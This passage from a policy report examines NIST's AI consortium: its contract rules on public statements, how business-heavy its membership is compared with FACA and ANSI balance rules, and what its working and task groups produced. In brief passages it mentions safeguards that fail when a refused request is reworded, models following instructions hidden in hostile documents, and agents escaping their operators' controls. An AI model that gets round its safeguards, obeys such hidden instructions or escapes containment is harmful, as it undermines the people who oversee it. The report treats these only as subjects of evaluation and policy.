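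An edit to one sentence is weak evidence by itself. The original promise was vague, and NIST may have meant that the work would be open only to members. But the new contract terms support the same conclusion as the edit.

The amended CRADA contains a fixed paragraph that members must stick to when they describe the consortium. In it, a member states that it is working with NIST on a new measurement science "to promote innovative and secure development and use of AI". The rest is a disclaimer about commercial products and a reference to the two official notices. NIST adds that "any further public statements should not be made" and that it will take unspecified "appropriate action" against members that go beyond the text.

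When asked whether members could say on LinkedIn that they were excited to join, NIST said that they may share posts about the consortium only if NIST published the original. It also said that its public affairs office will "review and clear" drafts of opinion articles and other outside publications. NIST does not specify which articles this covers. It presumably means articles about the consortium, since a company the size of Microsoft is unlikely to submit everything it publishes on AI.

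Some control is reasonable because a company that sells AI audits has an incentive to present its membership as a government endorsement, and a customer might believe it. NIST has to protect its reputation for neutrality, which is much of what makes its measurements useful.

The food agreement contains a similar paragraph but is less restrictive, offering it as text that members "may use" without further approval. A separate clause requires members to get written permission before using NIST's name in advertising, and they cannot disclose research results before the first joint publication. But the agreement does not limit them to the approved paragraph when they talk about the consortium.

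The AI consortium's rule covers criticism as well as advertising. It applies equally to a company that wants to advertise its membership and an advocacy group that wants to complain that industry is running a task group. NIST had not yet issued these terms when Data & Society's policy manager criticised the consortium in June 2025. A current member that wanted to publish a similar account would apparently have to get NIST's permission or leave.

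The rule also bars some claims that would be valuable evidence of industry influence but inconvenient for NIST. Under the present terms, for example, a company would break its contract by claiming credit for persuading a task group to adopt its preferred test.

NIST does publish the list of members and accept applications continuously, and it can publish whatever its task groups produce. A zero draft also has to leave the consortium eventually, because it is written to go to a private standards body. The public is therefore more likely to see finished work than to learn what was argued along the way, such as which tests a group rejected and who wanted to reject them.

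### Other ways to limit industry's influence

Other bodies have tried to prevent the problem by requiring a balance of views and holding meetings in public, or by limiting the share of votes that any one interest can have. NIST itself has tried letting anyone sign up.

Congress took the first approach in the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972. The act applies to groups that a federal agency sets up or uses for advice, unless all the members are federal employees. The agency must keep the membership fairly balanced in viewpoint and guard against improper influence by special interests. It normally has to announce meetings in advance, let the public attend, and make detailed minutes and other documents available. It can close a meeting for certain reasons, such as to discuss trade secrets or classified information.

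The act does not limit how many committee members can come from business. An agency could argue that a committee of 12 company engineers and eight academics was fairly balanced for a highly technical task. A federal official also has to approve each meeting's agenda, so the act would leave NIST with much of the control it has now. It would have a larger effect on openness. NIST would have needed a specific legal ground to restrict a plenary to members, as it did in December 2024, and would have had to keep detailed minutes.

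The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), a private organisation that accredits US bodies to write standards, takes the second approach. Its balance rule applies to the "consensus body", the group that votes on a standard. By its traditional test, no single interest category should make up more than one-third of the group for a safety standard, or more than half for any other standard. A body that misses the target has to seek participants from under-represented categories, unless ANSI has approved a different way of judging balance.

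Whether the consortium would pass the test depends on what counts as a single interest. The table shows the results for the 187 members on the October 2026 list, grouped by this report's categories.

| Members treated as one interest | Number | Share | Within half? | Within one-third? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All firms and industry bodies | 110 | 59% | No | No |
| All firms | 97 | 52% | No | No |
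| Frontier AI developers and other technology companies | 51 | 27% | Yes | Yes |
| The same companies plus sellers of AI testing or compliance services | 63 | 34% | Yes | No |

If firms and industry bodies count as one interest, the consortium exceeds both limits. It would need 33 more members from outside business to bring the business share down to half, or 143 to bring it down to one-third.

ANSI usually divides participants into producers, users and people with a general interest in the subject, rather than treating business as one interest. A bank that buys an AI system wants clear information about the system's faults, which the seller may prefer not to provide. Under these categories, JPMorgan Chase and Deere are mainly users. The 51 technology companies are the closest to producers, and their share is well within both limits.

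Adding the 12 firms that sell testing and compliance services changes the result for a safety standard, because the combined group has 63 members and the one-third limit allows 62. There is a reasonable case for putting these firms in a separate category, because a company paid to find faults has different interests from one that has to fix them. There is also a case for combining them when the subject is conformity assessment, since both kinds of company may prefer a standard that firms can meet by filling in a template.

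The consortium might therefore pass ANSI's balance test more easily than its overall share of firms suggests, but passing would not mean much. ANSI would look at the people voting on a particular standard, and NIST has not published who sits in each task group. A group could be more or less balanced than the consortium as a whole, and could even consist entirely of software companies.

NIST's Generative AI Public Working Group is an example of the third approach. NIST announced the group in June 2023, less than five months before the call for consortium members, and asked for volunteers to work together online. Volunteers had to fill in a form by 9 July. They could then help write guidance on applying the AI Risk Management Framework to generative AI, and later support NIST's work on testing. NIST did not mention a CRADA in the announcement.

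The working group was much easier to join than the consortium, which does not accept individuals. A researcher with no institution could volunteer. But open membership did not ensure a balanced group. Companies can more easily afford to let staff join during working hours, so a group with no limits on numbers may attract more company staff than anyone else. NIST used the working group for "gathering input", so its volunteers, like consortium members, did not control the final guidance.

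An obvious reply to these comparisons is that consortium members are supposed to run experiments, compare methods and share data, whereas Congress wrote the advisory-committee law for groups that give advice and ANSI wrote its balance rule for groups that vote. If two laboratories test the same model and get different scores, the number of companies in the consortium doesn't affect which laboratory made a mistake. Public meetings could also do harm if members were discussing how to get past a model's safeguards against helping with biological weapons.

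The reply is convincing for that kind of research, but less so when members help decide what is worth measuring. The task group that ranks gaps in evaluation science may produce something close to collective advice, particularly if NIST adopts its list. The advisory-committee law might still not apply, because the government's rules exclude meetings where an agency asks participants only for their individual views. That exclusion probably covers members who comment separately on a NIST document, as some in Task Group 8 did. No court appears to have considered how the law applies to the consortium.

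Zero drafts raise a similar difficulty, because the people who write them choose the definitions that everyone else starts with. Consortium members do not adopt the final standard, and if the draft goes to a body that follows ANSI's process, a more balanced group will vote on it later, which is a real safeguard. But suppose the drafters decide that the hospital's assistant should report errors per thousand words. A patients' group on the later committee could still argue for errors per letter, but it would have to persuade a committee that already has a complete draft and may include some of the companies that helped write it.

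## What did the first working groups produce?

The consortium's five original working groups have produced very little that the public can read. NIST summarised three sets of members' presentations from December 2024 in about a sentence each, but it does not appear to have published any document under the consortium's name. NIST issued guidance in 2024 and early 2025 on the subjects the groups covered. It credited that guidance to its own staff, a separate group of volunteers and people who sent in comments, so only indirect evidence connects the guidance to the consortium.

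### From nine tasks to five groups

NIST took most of the nine tasks in its November 2023 notice from the executive order on AI that President Biden had signed three days earlier. Section 4.1 of *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) gave the Commerce Department, acting through NIST, 270 days to produce guidelines on several subjects. NIST kept some of the order's wording almost intact. The order called for "guidance and benchmarks for evaluating and auditing AI capabilities", and NIST's second task was to develop "guidance and benchmarks for identifying and evaluating AI capabilities".

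By June 2024 the consortium had five working groups. Elham Tabassi, NIST's chief AI adviser, listed them on a slide in *AI Innovation Lab* (2024) and wrote that they "sustain, scale, and implement" parts of the order. NIST has not published a chart assigning the nine tasks to the groups, so the matches in this table are inferences from the wording.

| Task in the November 2023 notice | Closest working group | Related instruction in the order |
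|---|---|---|
| Guidelines and tools to help industry standards develop | Risk management for generative AI | Write a companion to the AI Risk Management Framework for generative AI |
| Benchmarks for capabilities, especially harmful ones | Capability evaluations | Start work on benchmarks for capabilities that could cause harm |
| Secure development of generative AI | Safety and security | Adapt NIST's secure-software framework to generative AI |
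| Testing environments | Unclear | Help make testing environments available |
| Red-teaming and privacy-preserving machine learning | Red-teaming | Write guidelines for red-teaming |
| Tools for authenticating digital content | Synthetic content | Report on authenticating, labelling and detecting synthetic content |
| Workforce skills | None | None in section 4.1 |
| How people understand and use AI | None | None in section 4.1 |
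| Dependencies between the organisations that build, supply and use AI | None | None in section 4.1 |

The tasks overlap. NIST listed testing environments both as a separate task and under secure development, and it mentioned privacy-preserving machine learning twice. Secure development also included guidance on "dual-use foundation models", the order's term for large general-purpose models that could pose a serious risk to security.

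A different part of the order contains the instruction on synthetic content, meaning images, text, audio and video that AI has made or substantially altered. The Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), an advocacy group, traced NIST's report on synthetic content to that instruction. The title of NIST's request for comments, quoted in the Massive Data Institute's *Formal Response*, cites section 4.5 along with sections 4.1 and 11.

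Three of the nine tasks did not get a working group. The most contentious omission was the study of how people understand and use AI, because Data & Society said a proposed group on society and technology had become the one on safety and security. Some firms may have preferred that outcome, but the order's deadlines for NIST offer a simpler explanation. Tabassi also listed those deadlines, and none concerned the three tasks.

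The groups' initial subjects therefore came largely from the White House. They included dangerous capabilities because Biden had asked for benchmarks in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity. Members could still have shaped the methods or put more effort into some subjects than others, but NIST would have needed work on all five even if no companies had joined.

### What members presented in December 2024

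NIST has described no work by the original groups other than what was covered in the plenary presentations on a reporting template, chemical and biological misuse, and safeguards.

The template was designed for use with NIST's generative AI profile, AI 600-1, which adapts the general AI Risk Management Framework to generative AI. NIST published the profile in July 2024 as *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework: Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile*. It covers 12 risks, including easier access to information about weapons, leaks of personal data, harmful bias and "confabulation", NIST's word for false statements that a model presents with confidence. It also suggests actions for organisations, mainly on governance, tracking where content came from, testing before release and disclosing incidents.

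NIST said the presentation gave findings on how organisations could use the template to share "risk management data and analysis". NIST did not say what questions the template contained, so the profile is the best guide to them. The company selling the hospital's discharge-letter assistant would presumably report which of the 12 risks applied, how it had tested for them and what it had done about the results. Confabulation would be high on the list, since NIST warns in the profile that a false summary of a patient's information could lead a doctor to the wrong diagnosis.

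The template's usefulness to the hospital would depend heavily on how the questions were worded. The hospital could begin to compare two assistants if sellers had to report their test results and how they got them. If sellers only had to say whether they had a testing policy, both could answer yes, and the hospital would learn almost nothing about the assistants' letters. That checklist would be closer to the kind of conformity tool that critics expect firms to favour.

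NIST does not appear to have published the template, and it has not named any organisation that filled it in. The word "findings" suggests that members had at least studied the idea or tried a draft, but it is unclear which ones did, or whether anyone used the template after the plenary.

The chemical and biological work had three parts, according to NIST. Capability assessment covers what a model can do. Threat modelling covers who might misuse it, what resources they would have and where a model would help them most. Evaluation methodology covers how to design a test whose result reflects the real danger. NIST named these areas but did not report what members had concluded about any of them. It would have had good reason to withhold some details, though a general account of which test methods worked poorly would be less sensitive than instructions for making a weapon.

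The work on safeguards covered the intentional misuse of models "deployed as a service", meaning that people use them on the developer's computers and don't have their own copy. Members assessed the difficulties of preventing such misuse and what to do next. A month later, the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) described safeguards as "often brittle", because a model that refuses a harmful request will often comply if the user rewords it.

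Two of the three presentations dealt with deliberate misuse, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that firms had already turned the consortium into a body for writing templates. But NIST chose which presentations to mention and said only that they were among "several key developments". Because the event was attached to an institute with "safety" in its name, NIST may also have given the safety work more prominence than its share of members' time justified.

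NIST's headline referred to research priorities for 2025, but the text did not list any. The summary also does not name the presenters, the working group chairs or the organisations that took part in each group. FedScoop reported a lack of public records of meetings, goals and accomplishments, and this summary is the only exception in the working groups' whole existence. NIST has not said which groups kept meeting in 2025.

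### What members said about the work

Members' own accounts add little. Borhane Blili-Hamelin, the BABL AI consultant whose attendance Werner described, praised the consortium as a "persistent space" for outside organisations to work on AI evaluation. He said the plenary left him "feeling hopeful", but did not describe a result or say how often his colleagues met. BABL AI sells AI audits and published his account as a press item, so he had little reason to criticise the consortium.

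One member, the Linux Foundation's AI and data group, described its involvement in an article on its website. White, Malaika and colleagues wrote that people from its generative AI community had joined all five working groups to contribute to discussions and "planned deliverables", but they did not say what the deliverables were. They also called the second working group "Synthetic Data", a term that usually means artificial data for training or testing models. This was probably a slip, since Tabassi's slides call it "Synthetic Content".

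An umbrella organisation with many technically trained contributors can do this more easily than a small charity. No member seems to have published figures on meetings or hours, so it is hard to say how much that mattered.

MLCommons, the benchmarking organisation, planned to contribute through its own safety working group, which it had formed a few months before it joined the consortium. That arrangement could be efficient, because engineers who were already designing a benchmark could bring it to NIST. But if MLCommons later published a test, outsiders could not easily tell which parts it had developed with NIST and which it would have developed anyway.

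MLCommons used the phrase "proven, scalable, and interoperable measurements and methodologies" in its announcement. The phrase also appears in NIST's November 2023 notice and in the fixed paragraph that members must now use. MLCommons may have copied the notice, or NIST may have been supplying approved wording from the beginning. Either way, the phrase is weak evidence of what MLCommons itself thought or planned to do.

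Other statements date from the launch, before members had done much. Elizabeth Barnes, the chief executive of METR, told NIST that she was "very excited to support" its efforts on evaluation. Data & Society later complained that NIST had not taken up civil society's concerns. This complaint is more informative because it describes a disagreement, but it is one organisation's account, and there is no public record from the working groups to check it against.

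### Whose work went into NIST's guidance?

NIST might have used the groups' work in its own publications without issuing anything in the consortium's name. The most likely places to find it are the generative AI profile, a report on synthetic content and draft guidelines on misuse. The evidence differs for each.

NIST mainly credited contributors other than the consortium for the generative AI profile. In the acknowledgments, it thanked "the community", the Generative AI Public Working Group and eight named staff and guest researchers. It mentioned the consortium only in a standard paragraph about NIST's work on AI. NIST says the profile's suggested actions mainly address governance, content provenance, testing before release and incident disclosure because the public working group's volunteers concentrated on those subjects.

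The dates also make a large contribution from the consortium unlikely. NIST released a draft of the profile on 29 April 2024, less than three months after it announced the consortium's members. Even if the work began in January, as NIST later said, the groups had at most four months before the draft came out. The draft already credited the public working group. NIST's review board approved the final version on 25 July, one day before the order's deadline.

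NIST named one outside group in the acknowledgments. If the consortium had done much of the writing, NIST would probably have named it too, especially as it was promoting the consortium at the time. Consortium members could still have helped revise the draft between April and July, and "the community" could include them. The template presented in December suggests that the working group on generative AI spent at least part of its time on how organisations might use the profile after NIST had written it.

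Many members submitted public comments on the draft, as anyone could. NIST lists 82 submissions on the profile, including comments from the members OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, METR, Data & Society and Queer in AI. Lockheed Martin and the Future of Life Institute, which were not on the inaugural member list, also commented.

Sixty-nine of the submissions came from organisations rather than individuals. Firms and industry bodies sent 54 to 62 per cent of these, depending on how one classifies six doubtful cases, and they make up 59 per cent of the consortium's members. An open call for comments therefore drew about the same proportion of business participants as the consortium, which suggests that the balance depends more on who has the staff and motive to take part than on NIST's admission rules.

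The acknowledgments in *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (NIST AI 100-4, 2024) are less useful. NIST again thanked "the community", along with ten staff and guest researchers, and said the report reflected consultations with "diverse stakeholders", including people who answered a public request for information. NIST named no outside groups, so the consortium's absence is weak evidence about whether its members helped.

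NIST lists 48 public submissions on the draft. Several came from organisations with a direct interest in how NIST described the tools for tracing content, such as Adobe, the watermarking company Digimarc and the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, which promotes a technical standard for recording content's origin. Groups that work against child sexual exploitation also commented, as did the World Privacy Forum, which had announced less than three weeks earlier that it was joining the consortium.

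One change between the draft and the final report shows how hard it is to trace influence. In the April draft, NIST listed "asserting ownership of content" among the purposes of the techniques it reviewed, and it included copyright problems in its opening list of harms. By November it had removed both. AI developers facing copyright claims might have welcomed the change, while the music-industry associations that commented on the draft probably did not. But NIST may have only wanted to keep a technical report out of a legal dispute. The public documents don't show who asked for the change or whether a working group had discussed it.

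The misuse guidelines, AI 800-1, are the most plausible place to look for the consortium's work, though the consortium isn't credited there either. The AI Safety Institute issued a first draft in July 2024 and a second, which has no acknowledgments page, in January 2025. NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* credits feedback on the first draft from more than 70 experts but does not mention the consortium.

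The second draft added an appendix of about 16 pages on chemical and biological misuse. NIST released the draft roughly six weeks after consortium members presented their work on the same subject at the plenary. Some of that work may well have gone into the appendix, because the institute's staff worked closely with the groups and needed expertise that was scarce. But the institute could also have drawn on government specialists, AI developers or the public comments, so the timing doesn't establish that the consortium contributed.

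Industry influence is easier to trace through public comments. The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA), which belonged to the consortium, says it asked NIST to label practices "aspirational" where NIST could not yet give technical guidance on them. In a footnote to its second draft, the U.S. AI Safety Institute accepts that organisations may be unable to meet some objectives fully because the science is not ready. This is close to what SIIA wanted, but other commenters may have asked for the same thing, or the institute may have reached that view by itself.

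The AI Alliance, which promotes openly released AI, says that NIST "adopted many of our recommendations" in the second draft. NIST said it had revised the guidelines to make them more useful to developers of open models, which fits the claim. The Alliance has an interest in telling its supporters that its lobbying worked, but outsiders can compare what it asked for with what NIST changed.

Consortium members could also comment publicly. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2025) did so on the second draft, describing itself as "an active member" of the consortium. If it had already made the same points in a working group, NIST would have heard them twice, but only the written comments would be public.

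The lack of records therefore limits the case both for and against industry influence. A company that persuaded a working group to drop a difficult test, or tried and failed, would have left no public trace. The documents do make it unlikely that firms used the consortium to write NIST's main guidance in 2024. Biden's order had set the subjects, the public working group had already shaped the profile, and firms could openly ask for changes without belonging to the consortium.

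## What do the 2026 task groups work on?

NIST announced six task groups in May 2026. Two write standards or documentation templates, two study how to evaluate AI, one does research with an intelligence agency, and one deals with chemical and biological security. NIST has since added a group on AI agents. None of the original six appears to have published anything yet, but the standards work is easier to judge than the rest because NIST has been drafting documents on testing and documentation since 2025.

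### The six groups

NIST described each group in one or two sentences in May and repeated the descriptions almost word for word in its July FAQs. It does not appear to have published the groups' work programmes, deadlines or members, so the last column of the table is partly inference.

| Task group | Partner or programme | Intended output | Likely first users |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI TEVV Zero Draft | NIST's Zero Drafts project | A preliminary standard on testing AI systems | Standards bodies, then companies that build or buy AI |
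| AI Documentation Cards | None named | Templates for documenting datasets, models, systems and tests | AI developers and their customers |
| AI Evaluation and Measurement Methods | None named | A ranking of gaps and open questions in evaluation science | NIST and researchers |
| Annotation for AI Risks and Validity | NIST's ARIA programme | A toolkit for assessing the risks and impacts of AI | Evaluators working on ARIA |
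| BENGAL | IARPA, the intelligence research agency | Ways to make language models more reliable and secure | Intelligence analysts |
| Chemical and Biological Security | None named | Shared insights on measurement and evaluation | Specialists who test models for these risks |

NIST is the main sponsor. It says its Information Technology Laboratory set up the consortium. ARIA (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI) is NIST's evaluation programme.

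The annotation group works on annotation, which means attaching labels to data by following instructions. Suppose two nurses mark the errors in letters drafted by the hospital's AI assistant. One treats a missing allergy as serious and the other as minor, so the assistant's error rate depends on which nurse read the letters. Clearer instructions would bring their labels closer together, but the labels would be valid only if they also reflected what could hurt a patient. NIST wants the group's toolkit to be "science-based" but has not explained what it would contain.

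BENGAL stands for Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations. NIST lists four problems for the group: misinformation, leaks of sensitive information, flawed reasoning and susceptibility to attack. Discrimination is not on the list, despite the word "bias" in the group's name. An analyst who uses a language model to summarise intelligence reports needs to know whether it might reveal a secret to the wrong colleague or follow an instruction hidden in a hostile document. NIST wants the group to explore "scalable solutions", so the group's work should include fixing these problems as well as measuring them. It is unclear whether IARPA funds any of this work.

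NIST promises less from the chemical and biological group. Its members are to "share insights" on emerging ways to measure and evaluate AI, which doesn't commit them to running a test or publishing a method.

### How a zero draft becomes a standard

NIST began its Zero Drafts project in March 2025, more than a year before it announced the task groups. It wanted standards to appear sooner and to draw on more kinds of expertise, because standards bodies can take a long time to agree and many of the people who use or study AI never take part in them. NIST describes a process with these steps:

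1. NIST proposes topics and asks outsiders which ones to prioritise, how broad each should be and what existing work to use.
2. For each topic it selects, NIST publishes a concept paper or outline.
3. NIST collects comments on the outline and writes a first full draft.
4. It revises the draft after further rounds of comments.
5. It submits the result to a private standards body as a proposal for a formal standard.

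NIST offered four topics and chose two, testing and documentation. The other two were a common vocabulary for the parts of AI systems and technical measures against the risks of synthetic content. NIST may return to them if it extends the project beyond the pilot. It says it based its choice on outside input and adjusted the topics to limit overlap with existing standards projects.

As the last step, NIST plans to send the documentation draft to INCITS/AI, a private-sector-led committee that represents the United States in international work on AI standards. INCITS/AI would then have to propose it to a joint subcommittee of the international standards organisations ISO and IEC. If the subcommittee accepted the project, its members would negotiate the text under their usual rules. Amironesei and Dunietz (2026), in *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation*, write that NIST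 expects to "contribute heavily" but would be only one of many participants. Either committee could reject the draft, and the final standard could differ greatly from what NIST sent.

The consortium is only one of NIST's sources of advice for these drafts. *AI Standards Zero Drafts*, a set of slides by Dunietz, lists it alongside email, listening sessions hosted by outside organisations, and an AI Standards Coordination Working Group. Anyone can send an email, and NIST makes written comments part of the public record.

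### A testing standard without specific tests

NIST appears to have published only an outline of the testing draft. It released the outline in July 2025, and its project page still listed only that outline when NIST updated the page on 30 July 2026.

NIST plans a general framework that organisations can apply to any AI system. It would set out common concepts and the limits of different methods, while each organisation would define its own requirements and objectives. NIST says the draft "will not focus on specific TEVV methods". NIST's outline, *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing, Evaluation, Verification*, had put such methods in an appendix because they were diverse and some were immature.

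A framework of this kind might explain how the hospital could design a test to suit its purpose. The hospital would decide that a wrong dose matters more than a spelling mistake, choose letters from a representative group of patients, and record how sure it was of the result. The standard would not supply the letters or set an acceptable error rate.

A good argument for this approach is that a test suited to discharge letters would not help a bank evaluate its fraud detector, and that a formal standard is hard to change once companies have built their procedures around it. But an organisation can follow a sound process and still set requirements that are too easy to meet. If the assistant's seller defines the requirements, it could test carefully for spelling mistakes alone and report that the product had passed. How well the standard works will depend on whether buyers have a say in the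 requirements and whether sellers have to publish them.

Frontier developers supported the project. In *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025), their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, thanked NIST for its effort and said it was drawing on the expertise of its member firms. The forum belongs to the consortium but sent its comments as an open letter, much as other members had commented publicly on NIST's 2024 drafts.

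### What a documentation card records

NIST has made more progress on documentation. In September 2025 it published an outline, *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on Documentation of AI Datasets*, and asked reviewers which parts of its templates should be requirements, recommendations or suggestions. The first full draft came out in July 2026. ANSI (2026) reported that it was the first draft from the whole pilot, which was meant to speed up standards and took about 16 months to produce it. NIST accepted comments until 16 September and said the next revision might be the last.

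The draft contains templates for documents that developers would publish about their datasets and models. These resemble what the task group calls documentation cards, though the group also covers whole AI systems and tests. NIST hasn't explained how the group and the draft are related. Two NIST employees wrote the draft, which does not mention the consortium. NIST released the draft before it expected the consortium's activities to resume.

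The basic model template has eight main fields. A developer must fill in only the one that identifies the model. NIST recommends another, on governance, and the other six, including evaluation, are optional. A document could therefore conform while doing little more than identifying the model. Amironesei and Dunietz say the templates are flexible because they have to suit every kind of model and organisation.

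The draft also has a more detailed version, called the default profile. The table uses invented entries to show how a developer might use it for the language model that the hospital's assistant runs on.

| Field | Status in the default profile | Possible entry |
|---|---|---|
| Description | Required | A language model that reads and writes text |
| Licence | Required if outsiders can use the model under specific terms | Commercial use allowed; some uses prohibited |
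| Intended task | Recommended if the model has defined tasks | Summarising and drafting documents |
| Limitations | Recommended if people are likely to try uses that the model suits badly | Often misreads tables of doses |
| Evaluation metrics and results | Recommended | Scores on three published summarising tests |
| Reliability of those results | Optional | How much the scores varied between runs |
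| Third-party evaluation | Optional | Who tested the model and what access they had |
| Incident reports | Recommended if the model was in use before this version of the card | Two cases in which summaries left out allergies |

The hospital could use the card to compare and shortlist models. NIST also recommends a machine-readable version, which would let the hospital search hundreds of models for those whose developers listed summarising as an intended task. From the entry on doses, the hospital would know what to test for itself before buying.

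An auditor would first check that the card had every required field and that each entry was in the right one. This would show that the card followed the template. To find out whether the entries were true, the auditor would also need the developer's test records. Amironesei and Dunietz write that documentation "should" be factual and precise, but the draft uses "should" for recommendations and "shall" for requirements. An auditor could argue that a false test score doesn't match the description of its field, but a direct requirement to be accurate would be clearer.

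Even a card that conforms to the default profile could contain no test results, because the profile only recommends them. The hospital can ask for more. The draft lets a certification scheme make recommendations mandatory, and any organisation may write a stricter profile for a particular industry or level of risk. A developer that claims conformity must also state whether it followed the basic template or a profile. A buyer that doesn't know the difference could easily assume that a card following only the basic template meets the stricter requirements of a profile.

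The card would still leave out much of the product the hospital was buying, because the draft covers only datasets and models. The assistant is a system that finds a patient's record, sends it to the model and perhaps checks the doses afterwards. The Center for Democracy and Technology had asked NIST for clearer guidance on documenting systems, according to CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance*. NIST left systems for future work, saying that practices for documenting them were less mature. The Documentation Cards group may take up that work, since NIST's description of the group includes systems.

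Amironesei and Dunietz report "strong indications from many stakeholders, most notably from industry" that common documentation would save time and effort. This is good evidence that industry demand helped put documentation on the agenda, but it does not show that firms asked for so few required fields. Hospitals, universities and small developers would also benefit from cards that were easier to compare.

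### What the card leaves unsaid about severe misuse

The draft has no field for chemical, biological or cyber misuse. If outside testers found that the model behind the hospital's assistant could give useful help to someone planning a biological attack, the developer could mention the test under third-party evaluation and describe the danger under "risk and impact analyses". Under training, it could record its efforts to make the model refuse harmful requests. It could also leave out all three entries and still claim to conform to the default profile.

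NIST recommends a risk analysis only if people have already publicly documented harm and traced it to the same model or a similar one. This condition works for common problems such as bad medical advice, which tend to leave a public record, but it works poorly for biological attacks because testing is meant to find the danger before anyone gets hurt.

The condition may matter less for well-known language models, since people have probably traced some kind of harm to most of them or to something similar. NIST would then recommend an analysis of known vulnerabilities, risks and impacts, including those that remained after the developer had tried to reduce them. But its only example of a risk to cover is the generation of illegal material, such as images of child sexual abuse, so a developer could follow the advice closely and still not think to mention weapons.

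Under the same condition, the draft requires developers to analyse a dataset's risks but only recommends that they analyse a model's. Amironesei and Dunietz don't explain the difference, which may be an oversight. The draft is unfinished, and some of its cross-references point to fields that don't exist.

The draft also leaves a gap by defining a model as only its structure and the numbers it learned in training. The definition excludes separate software that screens the model's answers for dangerous content, even when the developer sells the two together. A reader could therefore learn how the model behaved in a test without learning what protected the service the public used. NIST has asked reviewers whether and how it could include such parts without covering entire systems.

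There are reasons to keep some of this out of a public document. Amironesei and Dunietz warn that details of evaluations can help attackers, and a template for every model also has to work for a small program that predicts crop yields. They expect documents for regulators and business partners to be fuller. But a developer could reveal who had tested a model for biological misuse, and the general result, without publishing the prompts that worked. A stricter profile could require developers of the most capable models to disclose at least that. The chemical and biological group would be well suited to help write one, though NIST has not announced plans for it.

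### Standards, science, sponsors and hazards

NIST does not sort its task groups by purpose, so this report classifies them mainly by what NIST expects each group to produce and who would use it first. Groups working on severe hazards are classified more by subject than by the form of their output.

- **Standards and conformity work** produces a draft standard or common template that people could check a product or document against. TEVV Zero Draft and Documentation Cards belong here.
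- **General evaluation science** tries to improve measurement across many uses of AI. AI Evaluation and Measurement Methods fits this description, and so does Annotation for AI Risks and Validity.
- **Research for a government sponsor** serves a purpose that an agency outside NIST has set. BENGAL is the only example.
- **Work on a severe hazard** concerns harm that could kill or injure large numbers of people. Chemical and Biological Security is the only one of the six that clearly qualifies.

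The annotation group is the hardest to classify. It could reasonably count as sponsored research, since ARIA is a government programme. It counts here as evaluation science because NIST runs both ARIA and the consortium, and because the toolkit could help assess many kinds of AI. If companies later used the toolkit to show customers that their products were safe, it would also become a conformity tool.

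The Documentation Cards group could instead be classed as measurement science, because a good template for recording tests would help scientists repeat them. It still belongs with standards because NIST wants "standardized, practical templates" and the related zero draft includes rules for claiming conformity. The chemical and biological group would count as evaluation science if output were the only criterion, since the only outputs NIST mentions for it are measurement and evaluation approaches.

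On this classification, two of the six groups work on standards and conformity. A broader definition, covering any method or tool a company might adopt to show that its product works, could add the annotation and measurement groups, for a total of four. That definition is too broad to be much use, because almost any good test can help a seller as well as a buyer. Even so, it would leave out BENGAL and the group on chemical and biological security.

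Task Group 8, the later group on AI agents, probably belongs with the severe hazards. Its emphasis on containment suggests NIST is concerned that an agent that escapes its operator's controls could do worse than waste computing time. If it is included, two of the seven known groups work on standards and two on severe hazards. The group's number implies that there is also a Task Group 7, which NIST does not appear to have described in public. These counts do not measure how much effort goes into each area.

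### What changed since 2024

NIST has not published a chart linking the old groups to the new ones. The closest matches, judging by the descriptions, are these:

| Working group in 2024 | Closest work in 2026 | What happened to the subject |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management for generative AI | Documentation Cards; Annotation for AI Risks and Validity | Continues in part |
| Synthetic content | BENGAL's work on misinformation | Lost its own group |
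| Capability evaluations | AI Evaluation and Measurement Methods; Chemical and Biological Security | Continues in part |
| Red-teaming | BENGAL's work on susceptibility to attack | Lost its own group |
| Safety and security | Chemical and Biological Security; Task Group 8 | Continues in part |

The chemical and biological security group most clearly continues earlier work, since it is the only group that NIST says it is "restarting". It was not one of the five working groups in 2024, so it was presumably a smaller team within one of them. It now has the same formal status as the groups writing standards.

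Members also worked on documentation earlier, presenting a risk-reporting template in December 2024, though the new cards are meant to describe datasets, models, systems and tests. NIST hasn't said whether the new group will reuse the earlier work.

Coverage of synthetic content has shrunk the most. The topic had a working group in 2024 and was one of four that NIST offered for zero drafts. One possible draft would have set common terms for techniques such as watermarking, and another would have covered how to measure whether those techniques worked. BENGAL's list includes misinformation, but this is a narrower subject because the group aims to help intelligence analysts use language models with confidence.

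Red-teaming remains mainly as a method that groups working on other topics may use. For example, a developer may report red-team findings on a model card but does not have to. None of the six descriptions mentions the safeguards against misuse that members discussed in December 2024, or tests of whether a model could help with a cyberattack. Task Group 8 may cover some of this, since an agent's capabilities could include breaking into computers.

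NIST can continue work on a subject without giving it a separate task group in the consortium. Testing environments were on its task list in 2023, and in July 2024 it released Dioptra, free software for testing AI systems, according to NIST. None of the six groups has testing environments as its stated subject, but in July 2026 NIST launched a testbed programme that evaluates models on data that NIST holds back, according to ExecutiveGov.

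The TEVV group is the most direct evidence of a move toward standards. NIST listed help for industry standards among the consortium's tasks in 2023, but none of the five groups in 2024 had a name indicating that it would draft one. Research with an intelligence agency and work on containing agents also have separate groups for the first time. Work on severe hazards is now more visible, and the groups on synthetic content and red-teaming are gone.

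### Activity since August 2026

NIST does not appear to have announced a meeting, document or finding from any of the original six groups since August. Members of Task Group 8 made the only documented contribution, commenting on October's guidance about AI agents. The guidance's ten practices cover preparing for, detecting, responding to, recovering from and reporting an incident. They include confirming that an agent is contained before it resumes work, and notifying the government.

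NIST wants Task Group 8 to bring together organisations that develop and evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks, according to MeriTalk. Few of the consortium's members do this work, and those that do are mainly frontier developers and specialist testers.

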